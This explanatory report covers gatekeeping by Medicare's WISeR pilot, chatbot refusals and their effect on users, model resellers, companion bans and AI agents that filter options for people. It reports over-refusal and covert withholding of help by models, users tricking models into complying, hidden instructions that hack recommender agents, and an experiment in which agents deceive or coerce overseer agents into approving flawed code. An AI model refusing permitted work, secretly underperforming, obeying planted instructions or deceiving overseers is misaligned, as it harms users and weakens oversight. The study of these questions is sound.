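EFF obtained about 1,000 pages of records through its lawsuit. CMS expected the companies to answer each request within three days, but they missed this deadline for many requests, and one went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson describes letters in which CMS complained about four of the six companies. In early February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter. Arizona's company hadn't sent any letters to patients or doctors by late February, as far as CMS could tell. The company blamed a late start and technical faults, and said its clinical reviews hadn't suffered.

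Innovaccer, the company handling requests in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Yet by March, doctors were reporting waits of several weeks and patients in tears. These delays would not appear in a count of denials.

The number of denials is uncertain. EFF puts it at more than 20,000 for two companies in the first three months, but Terzo reports 5,944 for two companies over the same length of time, citing the same release of records. Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS told the company in March that its denials raised questions. A high denial rate is a good reason to have independent doctors check a sample, though it doesn't prove that the refusals were wrongful, because many requests may have broken Medicare's rules or lacked documents.

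Washington's hospitals gave detailed reports of the longest delays. In a survey of 16 of them, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Cantwell opposes the pilot and the hospitals lose money when it refuses a procedure, so neither is a neutral source. But the records EFF obtained support the complaints about delay.

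### What did the patients do instead?

Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were needed. Doctors disagree about whether even the typical patient needs steroid injections. In a 2014 trial by Janna Friedly and colleagues, *A Randomized Trial of Epidural Glucocorticoid Injections for Spinal Stenosis*, 400 people with a narrowed spine got either a steroid with a local anaesthetic or the anaesthetic alone. The steroid added little or nothing. Averages like this can hide patients who do benefit, and the trial didn't test what happens when someone who has relied on injections for years suddenly can't get one.

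Even if the injection works no better than a placebo, patients who feel better after it may manage without opioids, so refusing it may lead some to ask for them. Andrew Jones, who runs a hospital group in Washington, told Cantwell's office he worried that patients might turn to harmful and addictive painkillers. RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* states as fact that some patients were doing so. It appears to summarise the same report, which contains only Jones's worry and no count of patients.

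The cases that reporters and politicians have described mostly involve waiting. In March, Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired postman in Washington, was refused an injection for severe back pain. He tried to pay for it himself, but his provider wouldn't let him during the appeal. He cancelled an anniversary cruise and could hardly leave the house until the approval came, more than seven weeks after the first request. In Oklahoma, a cattle farmer named Bill Curry drove ten hours in total for an injection that used to require five hours of driving, according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

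Some patients could also avoid the review by travelling to another state, because the rules depend on where the treatment takes place. Someone in northern Oklahoma, for example, could drive to Kansas. If many people did this, the study would overstate how much treatment had stopped, because the comparison states would gain the injections that the pilot states lost.

Others may have had surgery, tried physiotherapy, or put up with the pain. Researchers could study much of this using Medicare's records, which cover operations, hospital visits and, for most people, prescriptions. They could compare opioid prescriptions and spinal surgery among people with back pain in the six states with those elsewhere, as Neprash and Barnett did for injections. The records wouldn't show street drug use, but they would include many overdoses.

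EFF found a 2025 planning document in which CMS considered adding more urgent services, such as cancer treatment and air ambulances, in later years. Edgerly's wait made him miss a cruise and left him in pain for weeks, but a cancer can spread in seven weeks, and a patient who needs an air ambulance can't wait at all.

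## AI assistants that refuse requests

When a chatbot declines a question, it withholds information or help. One refused to tell Ines whether a pill was dangerous to take with her antidepressant. The developer couldn't see her prescription or find out why she was asking. One change to the developer's rules can also affect a huge number of conversations. But Ines could ask another chatbot within seconds, whereas a patient may wait weeks for another clinic. Researchers have measured how often people abandon a conversation after a refusal, but not where they go next.

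### Where refusals come from

Developers can train a model to refuse, put separate filters around it, or do both (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). Training rewards some answers over others, which makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded kind. Anthropic has its model, Claude, critique and revise its own answers against a written "constitution", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies so that they can reason about what is safe. A filter is a second program that reads the user's message or the model's reply and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Somebody has to choose the filter's threshold, as with the score at Marta's clinic.

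Both methods rely on the text of a conversation, where harmless requests often resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest*, by Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024), includes 250 safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama 2, a model from 2023, refused 38% of them outright. Later models handle such obvious cases better. Questions that could have either a good or a bad purpose are harder, because no reader could tell which from the words alone.

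To test refusals, Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages about 421 social issues, text that ought to be uncontroversial. The models refused 1.2% to 3.9% of the requests, depending on the system. These refusals can't have withheld information, because the user had just supplied it.

Refusal rates also changed without any announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and early that September GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills. Texas legislators were passing a bill on mailing such pills at about the same time, but the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. Someone who relied on GPT-5 for this subject would have had no warning before it stopped answering.

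### What users do after a refusal

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a request one time and refuse it the next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this as a natural experiment. If chance decides which of two near-identical requests the model refuses, any difference in what the users do next should come from the refusal.

Kireyev used two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS comes from a research website where people tried different models in 2023, and WildChat comes from a free service that offered OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025. Another AI model labelled the chatbot's first reply in each conversation as a refusal or an answer. Kireyev then kept the requests that a moderation program rated as at least slightly risky and recorded whether the user sent another message.

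Exact matches are too rare to use alone, so Kireyev also trained models to predict two things from each request: the chance of a refusal, e, and the chance that the user would write again after an answer, m₀. Let T be 1 if the chatbot refused and 0 if it answered, let Y be 1 if the user wrote again and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of all requests refused. The estimated effect on refused users is the average, over all conversations, of

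[T(Y − m₀) − (1 − T)(Y − m₀) × e/(1 − e)] / p

The first term compares what refused users did with what the model predicts they would have done if the chatbot had answered. The second term corrects errors in that prediction using data from users who got an answer. It gives the most weight to those whose requests the chatbot was likely to refuse, since they most resemble the refused group.

In one example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for a cartoon plot in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and answered once. After one of the refusals, the user left. That user's predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29.3%, so the conversation contributes −0.293/0.163, or about −1.8. The user who received an answer also left, which contributes about +2.2 because it suggests that the prediction was too high. The average contribution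 across all 36,410 conversations is −0.134, so a refusal made users 13.4 percentage points less likely to write again.

The study covers 19 combinations of a model and a dataset, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate:

| Model | Conversations | Change in users who wrote again (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
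| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
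| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven combinations show a significant drop of about 3 to 17 points, and six show no clear effect. The narrow interval for GPT-4.1 mini suggests that refusals made almost no difference, but the data for GPT-4o mini on risky requests are consistent with anything from a large drop to a small rise.

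Simply comparing refused and answered users would often have been misleading. For Koala-13b, that comparison gives a gap of 21 points, which shrinks to 3 after the adjustment, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot does. Part of the effect could still come from a factor the adjustment misses, such as a style of phrasing that gets more refusals and is more common among users who give up easily. In six of the 13 combinations, such a factor would need to at least triple the odds of refusal to explain away the result.

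The drop in messages probably understates how much refusals put people off. Of the refused users who wrote again, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying, so their further messages don't show that they were satisfied. Persistence sometimes worked, because a model that refuses partly by chance may comply on another attempt. Users who got an answer, meanwhile, may have left because they had what they needed.

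The newest of these models dates from April 2025, so all of them are old by the standards of late 2026. Many of the users were enthusiasts testing a free research tool, so the results may not apply to a bank's chatbot or a companion app. The logs also end when the user leaves, so they don't show whether that person gave up, searched the web or opened a less careful chatbot. The study therefore can't be used to estimate a diversion share or a harm ratio.

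### Unofficial resellers

AI companies also refuse service to whole countries. OpenAI doesn't let people in China, Russia or Iran connect to its models directly, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) refers customers to a separate policy on supported regions. Companies have legal and security reasons for these limits, but the limits also exclude students and researchers with ordinary needs. Some buy access from unofficial resellers, who also attract customers with lower prices and easier payment.

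Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. In late 2025 they tested 24 products, eight advertised models from each of three services. To identify the model behind each product, they sent the product a set of questions and compared its replies with a database of known models. They call this fingerprinting, because each model's replies have recognisable patterns of phrasing.

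Eleven of the 24 products (46%) failed the test. Two services charged roughly the official price for what they advertised as GPT-5, but the replies matched GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. Six of the 11 products that failed matched a clearly weaker model. Four others matched a larger or newer model from the same company. Sellers would have little obvious reason to make that substitution, so the test may sometimes confuse closely related models.

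The test seems fairly reliable. When Zhang and colleagues set up products whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest products would produce fewer than one failure on average. A second test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model, also found differences in most comparisons.

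A product that passes can still be much worse than the original. All three services sold a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had the right fingerprint but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have cut the computing time the model has for reasoning. The share of wrong answers rose from 16% to about 63%, so if harm rises in proportion to wrong answers, the harm ratio for that product is about 3.9. Other models lost much less accuracy, so this is close to the worst case.

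Buyers can't easily protect themselves. A higher price didn't predict better quality, 15 of the 17 services had no clearly identified owner, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared. A reseller can also read the messages that pass through its system. Some people who use resellers to get around access restrictions unknowingly receive a substitute for the service they wanted. The study doesn't show how many excluded people use resellers, how many go without, or how many choose a legal local model, which may serve them well.

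### Questions about drugs

Advice that makes drug use less dangerous, which doctors call harm reduction, is a difficult case for a chatbot. Ines may take the pill whether or not she gets an answer, so a warning about an interaction could save her life. But a detailed answer could make someone else feel safe enough to take a drug they would otherwise avoid.

Whether answering is better than refusing depends first on whether the answers are right. In *Evaluating Generative AI Responses to Real-World Drug-Related Questions*, Salvatore Giorgi and colleagues (2024) had addiction clinicians rate replies from ChatGPT and Llama 2 to questions from online recovery forums. The clinicians rated the replies highly on the whole, but some replies gave the wrong emergency helpline, overlooked suicidal thoughts or endorsed withdrawing from drugs at home, which can be fatal. In *HRIPBench*, Kaixuan Wang and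 colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,160 question-and-answer pairs about safe limits, quantities and combinations of drugs. Even the best models of the time struggled, and some answers would have put users in serious danger.

Both kinds of error can affect the same person. SFGate (2026) reported on a Californian student who died of an overdose in 2025 after 18 months of asking ChatGPT about drugs. It refused his first question about a dose, and he replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose. He kept asking, and in later conversations the chatbot advised him on taking drugs and even encouraged him. The refusal didn't stop him, but he needed an accurate warning and help rather than a more obliging chatbot.

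These studies measure the quality of answers. People refused by a chatbot plausibly turn to forums, dealers or guesswork, but nobody seems to have counted them or compared their overdoses with those of people who got an answer. A forum isn't always worse than a chatbot, because experienced users may know about a contaminated batch that no chatbot has information on. A poisons helpline is better than either, so a refusal that gives Ines the number is far safer than one that just ends the conversation.

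### Removing minors from AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion companies, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Several families had sued it, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024. These users lost a relationship, or something that felt like one, which they can't replace with another source of information.

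In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Some of these apps make it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular apps respond when a user says goodbye, and found in experiments that manipulative replies kept people talking for longer. A teenager who loses access to such an app may be better off.

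The best evidence on losing an AI companion comes from adults. After the app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and that these users were more likely to mourn. *Deletion, Departure, Death* (Banks, 2024) reports a survey of 58 users of another app, Soulmate, as it closed. Their reactions ranged from indifference to deep grief, and some tried to recreate their companion on a rival service. This is direct evidence that some users substitute one service for another, but it comes from a small group who chose to answer a survey about their loss.

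Displacement among minors is feared but has not been shown. Teenagers might move to apps with weaker safeguards, lie about their age, or confide in a general chatbot, but they might also talk more to friends. Nobody has published data on what Character.AI's young users did after the ban or how they fared. The company reduced their access gradually, cutting chat time to two hours a day before ending it, but the whole process took less than a month. A researcher with browsing data could follow these users, as others followed Parler's.

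### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI now treat unnecessary refusals as failures. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists signs of excessive caution, such as refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms, assuming bad intent, or giving poor answers to medical questions. According to the document, failing to help has a real downside even when refusing is the right choice.

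Some of Claude's rules cover what happens after a refusal. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but by default it should still tell users what it can't help with, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere". It should also give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. If Ines had already swallowed the pill and asked a shop's customer-service bot for help, the bot should at least have given her that information or referred her to emergency services.

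Under the constitution, Claude should also consider how much its help adds to what is freely available. If a dangerous fact is on the first page of a web search, a refusal prevents little harm. But this consideration covers only the harm an answer would do, and the net effect of a refusal depends just as much on whether refused users turn to worse sources. For example, information about a drug interaction may be easy to find, but a user who looks for it on a forum may get it wrong.

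Claude is also supposed to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Like a clinic policy based on what happened to the last few hundred patients it refused, this approach doesn't depend on whether one person's story is true. There are a few requests Claude should always refuse. Under its constitution, it should withhold serious help with mass-casualty weapons even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because a rare case of misuse could kill so many people.

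The constitution isn't evidence of what Claude does, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model's behaviour may depart from it. At least one of the company's safeguards also conflicted with the principle of telling users when they aren't getting help. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5, which described measures that would make the model less effective at developing advanced AI and stated that these "will not be visible to the user".

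Anthropic said the measures affected 0.03% of developers, and that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms. Visible refusals would make the measures easier to get around. But Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, points out that a customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or was designed to withhold help. Someone who doesn't know they were refused also can't appeal the refusal or look for help elsewhere.

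OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. It had traditionally taught them either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). This works badly for "dual-use" questions, where a general answer is safe but a detailed one could help an attacker. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, perhaps for a display or a bomb.

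Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained models to judge the safety of the answer rather than guess the user's intent. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, and the reward is their product. With invented scores from 0 to 1, full bomb instructions might get 1 × 0 = 0, a flat refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and an explanation of fireworks safety 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. OpenAI reports that the method improved both safety and helpfulness, but some questions have no useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part.

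### Flat refusals and partial answers

People prefer partial answers to flat refusals, at least in experiments. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people questions to ask, along with a good or bad reason for asking, and showed them one of five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, general information without usable details, or a full answer. General information cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The reason for asking made almost no difference, and participants liked full answers best even when playing someone with bad intentions.

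Joel Wester and colleagues (2024) also found in an earlier experiment that brief denials frustrated people more than replies that redirected them. Kireyev's results suggest that wording may affect behaviour as well as opinions. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the chance that a user would send another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones by 9.6. But requests that got long refusals may have differed from those that got short ones, so length may not explain the gap.

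Models often refuse in ways that are likely to annoy people. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Most models usually justified a refusal by saying the request was wrong, rather than that the company's rules forbade it. This may suit someone who wants to hurt a neighbour, but someone who is ashamed of their drug use may take it as a reason not to ask anybody.

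Zheng and colleagues define their favoured reply as deliberately vague, with no statement of refusal, so that it looks like cooperation. Users may like it partly because they don't notice that anything is missing. If Ines gets two pleasant paragraphs about looking after her health, she may conclude that there was nothing to worry about. A safer reply would give the general information, state plainly what it leaves out and name a better source, though it might score slightly worse in a satisfaction survey. The experiment measured how people felt about a reply, not what they did next, so it doesn't show which version leads to less harm.

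### Does refusing matter if people can ask elsewhere?

The case against refusing has become stronger as open-weight models have improved. Anyone can download one, run it, and retrain it not to refuse, and its developer can't monitor the conversations or take the model back. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones available to the public. If a closed model refuses something that an open one will soon do nearly as well, the refusal may only send users to a model with no safeguards.

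This argument assumes that people who are refused actually go elsewhere, as does the excuse that someone worse will supply what was refused. In practice, even small obstacles deter some of them. After age-check laws took effect, about a fifth of the viewing time they restricted on pornography sites ended, although most of the rest continued through VPNs. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware or a hosting company, which may have its own rules. Average test scores are also a poor guide to any particular dangerous skill, for which the gap could be longer or shorter than three months.

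A refusal barely hinders either Ines or a poisoner if a good substitute is easy to reach. Without one, the refusal may stop the poisoner but also leave Ines without an answer. The people a developer most wants to stop may be the most persistent. An attacker with a plan can spend a week setting up another model, while someone worried about a pill at a party may ask once and then guess. Refusals work better against people who act on impulse or have only a passing interest in doing harm, and there may be many more of them than determined attackers.

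For the most dangerous requests, a refusal can be worthwhile even if it often fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask for a certain detail about a pathogen and one of them wants to use the pathogen as a weapon. An answer would raise that person's chance of killing 10,000 people by one percentage point, and there is a 50% chance that they would find the detail elsewhere after a refusal. Refusing everyone would prevent 50 deaths on average (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5). That easily justifies inconveniencing the other 999,999 people, unless the refusals also delay research that would have saved more than 50 lives. Giving verified researchers separate access would reduce those delays.

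The same calculation gives a very different result for Ines's question. An attacker doesn't need to know whether a party drug interacts with an antidepressant, so a refusal prevents little harm to anyone else. It might discourage a few people from taking the drug, but those who take it anyway do so without a warning. Even a three-month delay is useful against a weapon or a software flaw if governments and companies use the time to prepare, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide tonight whether to take a pill.

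## AI agents that decide and filter for other people

A chatbot that declines a question leaves the user free to ask it elsewhere. An AI agent can have more control over the outcome, because it may reject a job application itself or choose which three of several hundred products a shopper sees.

Researchers know much less about agents than about websites or welfare offices. The explanation of how a shortlist can decide an outcome is a mathematical argument. The evidence on biased recommendations and on agents that pressure each other comes from laboratory experiments, and the one large set of real decisions involves an older kind of hiring software. None of these studies tracked what people did after being refused.

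### Three positions an agent can hold

An agent can decide for an institution, choose for a user, or act for a user on a website whose owner would rather keep it out. Ray, the man whose benefits office wrongly refused to help with his rent, could encounter all three in one week.

Ray applies for a job at a warehouse, and the warehouse's AI agent rejects him. The company may tell him that he didn't get the job, but not which part of his application counted against him. He also can't reach anyone who could listen to an explanation and change the decision. Other organisations could use agents in the same way to decide on refunds or prescriptions.

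On Wednesday Ray asks his AI assistant to find him a loan. It compares 40 lenders and shows him three, all expensive. A local credit union would lend to him at a fair rate, but it takes applications only by phone, so the assistant leaves it out. Nobody has refused Ray anything, and he could call the credit union that afternoon if he knew it existed. Marta at least knew that the clinic had turned her down and that she would have to try something else.

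On Friday he tells the assistant to order a phone charger from the cheapest shop, but the shop's site blocks AI agents. He can still visit the site himself, so he loses only a few minutes. The same block could do much more harm to a blind shopper who relies on an agent to read the pages and press the buttons.

The warehouse and the shop are obviously gatekeepers. The company that runs the assistant is also a gatekeeper, although its records would show only that a customer chose one of three loans and was satisfied.

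### How a shortlist can decide the outcome

Agenda control means choosing the options that other people choose from. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) treat it as one of three ways people can lose control of collective decisions to AI. The other two are removing people from decisions and giving AI systems a say in them. The model comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

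Its central idea is the *decisive coalition*, a group that can settle a choice regardless of what everyone else wants. On a panel of three that votes by majority, any two members form one. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. People have completely lost control when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

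An invented hiring panel shows how agenda control works. Three managers rank three candidates:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Ana | Ben | Cal |
| Manager 2 | Ben | Cal | Ana |
| Manager 3 | Cal | Ana | Ben |

Suppose software reads the applications and chooses two finalists, and a panel of three managers votes between them. If the finalists are Ana and Ben, Ana wins by two votes to one. If they are Ben and Cal, Ben wins, and if they are Ana and Cal, Cal wins. Whoever chooses the finalists therefore determines the winner, even though the software has no vote and the managers vote as they like. Voting strategically doesn't help the managers, because with only two candidates left, they can't do better than vote for the one they prefer.

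Once the software has left Ana out, the managers can't hire her, even if all three want to. If the software counts as a participant, guaranteeing that a particular candidate is hired takes the software and two managers, so the smallest decisive coalition has grown from two members to three, one of them an AI. Someone who counted only voters would miss this change, because any two managers would still seem to form a decisive coalition, and all its members would be human. If the software sent only one finalist and the panel had to accept, the software would be decisive by itself.

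The software has less of this power when the managers agree. If they all preferred Ana to Ben and Ben to Cal, the software could keep Ana out, but then Ben would beat Cal. Its power increases again when the list of options is long. Software that narrows 500 products to three can leave a shopper with her 498th choice by showing her only the three she likes least.

A shopping agent might omit good options because it can't read a seller's website, because its developer earns a commission, or because a seller has influenced it. These causes are more likely than a company deliberately designing the agent to hide good options. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable* (2026) tests the effect of labels such as "#1 Best Seller" and of hidden instructions that tell an AI to prefer a certain product or job applicant. According to its subtitle, such biases easily "hack" a language model's recommendations.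 A shopper who sees only the final shortlist would have no reason to suspect that the recommendations were influenced.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. A falling rate could be a warning sign, but it could also mean the recommendations have improved. People also can't override the omission of an option they never knew about. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, so he can compare its answer with them. This would help Ray only if he had already heard of credit unions.

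The RAND model shows that an AI can control an outcome without making the final decision. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

### People who follow a biased recommendation

Companies often reassure applicants that a person makes the final decision. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an experiment that tested how much this protects applicants. More than 500 people chose the best candidates for one of 16 occupations. Some worked without AI, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was either unbiased or favoured candidates of a certain race regardless of their qualifications.

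Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7%. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time, and when it favoured non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. Participants followed the AI about equally often in both directions, so their own stereotypes can't be the main explanation for their choices.

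The 90% figure might not apply to a real company. The participants had little reason to resist a recommendation because they didn't have to work with whoever they chose. A real system might also be less consistently biased. But recruiters with hundreds of applications to read might check less carefully than the participants did.

The result is still a reason to doubt that human reviewers will catch an AI's mistakes, including the clinicians who must review every refusal in Medicare's WISeR pilot. Clinicians have expertise that the participants may have lacked, but Wilson and Caliskan point to similar findings from experiments in medical diagnosis. Agenda control is even harder for a reviewer to correct, because the panel that receives only two finalists can't see the other candidates, whereas the participants could see those the AI didn't recommend.

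### Rejected by every employer

Clinics that run the same software tend to refuse the same patients, and employers that share a model can reject the same applicants. If five employers each reject 20% of applicants, all five reject about 0.03% of people when their decisions are independent, but they can all reject the same 20% when they share one model. Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*.

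Real employers fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The software then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider anyone else.

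The company kept each person's game results for 330 days and used them again for later applications. If someone played badly in January because of a cold, those results would still count in applications to other employers until December. In some cases, two employers shared a model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other.

On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If its decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected for all of them (0.418⁴), and about 0.02% of people who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% for four positions and 4% for ten. Using each position's own rejection rate for a more careful comparison, Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected for every position they applied to than would be expected by chance.

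It's less clear how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. Some applicants may be weaker, and even five unconnected recruiters would reject a weak applicant more often than a strong one. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies' rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that lead recruiters to agree. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the quality of the real applicants.

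A simulation also shows that people rejected everywhere they applied could still have been recommended elsewhere. The researchers had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people don't apply for every job, and they can't tell which models would recommend them. When the simulation limited people to jobs related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

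Averages across all employers also hid racial differences. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators normally look more closely when the ratio falls below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation. The overall ratio met that standard, but about 11% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, which a vendor that reported only the overall ratio would miss.

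### Language models that read CVs

The pymetrics classifiers were much simpler than the language models that now read applications. Using language models from several companies may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

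Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked people randomly, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰).

Random ranking is a weak baseline, though, because firms should agree to some extent about who is qualified, especially when they all use the same job description, as they did in the simulation. If the firms had agreed completely, 75% of applicants would have got no interview, far more than the 20% in the simulation. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. If models' mistakes keep becoming more similar as the models improve, today's models may agree more. But a simulation with 60 CVs can't show how many real people they shut out.

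*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes another way people could face the same judgement everywhere. In its hypothetical welfare scenario, interactions between AI agents lead to "implicit social scoring", a rating of people that emerges without anyone designing it.

### Does a shared model leave more people out?

Using a shared model may change who misses out without changing how many do. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, imagine 100 candidates and 90 firms that will each hire one person. Ten people go without a job whether the firms use one model or 90. If the firms share a model, those ten are the candidates it ranks lowest. Even a candidate whom every firm ranks second can miss out when the firms use different models, because each firm has a different first choice.

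Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in a single model. If it discriminates, tracing the outcome to one ranking is easier than working out how 90 rankings combined to produce it. They think a stronger case for using different models is that each may detect something the others miss. One system could combine them all and keep that advantage, though this may not be practical.

The argument about numbers is convincing for jobs, because a firm that rejects Ray still has a vacancy to fill. It doesn't apply to gates without a fixed number of places. When a clinic refuses Marta because she scores above 70, no other patient gets a prescription as a result. Likewise, a wrongful refusal of most welfare benefits doesn't make another claimant eligible. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed threshold, more people would get through if the firms used different models.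 They object that this would require more jobs, but a clinic can write more prescriptions and a benefits office can approve more claims.

Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters if the same people miss out each time. Ten people who are each unemployed for a month will usually suffer less than one person who is unemployed for ten months. That person may run out of savings, and employers may be less willing to interview someone with a long gap in their CV. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on both problems, but their own data end with the software's recommendation and don't show who eventually got a job or what people did after a series of rejections.

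### Agents that pressure other agents

When an employer's agent rejects Ray, his own agent might write back and argue his case. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well one agent can sway another. In three of their five test settings, an agent asked an overseer agent to approve something the overseer had grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the requesting agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

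The table shows how much each instruction raised the approval rate, in percentage points:

| Method | All runs with the instruction | Runs in which the agent tried the method and broke no other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | +31 | +36 |
| Persuasion | +19 | +18 |
| Coercion | +6 | +15 |

Some of the increase probably came from repeated requests. An agent told to exert influence could keep trying after a rejection, up to four messages, while a run without the instruction ended at the overseer's first decision. Coercion had the smallest and least consistent effect, partly because one Claude model refused to use it in 95% of its runs. In the privacy review, coercion had no effect.

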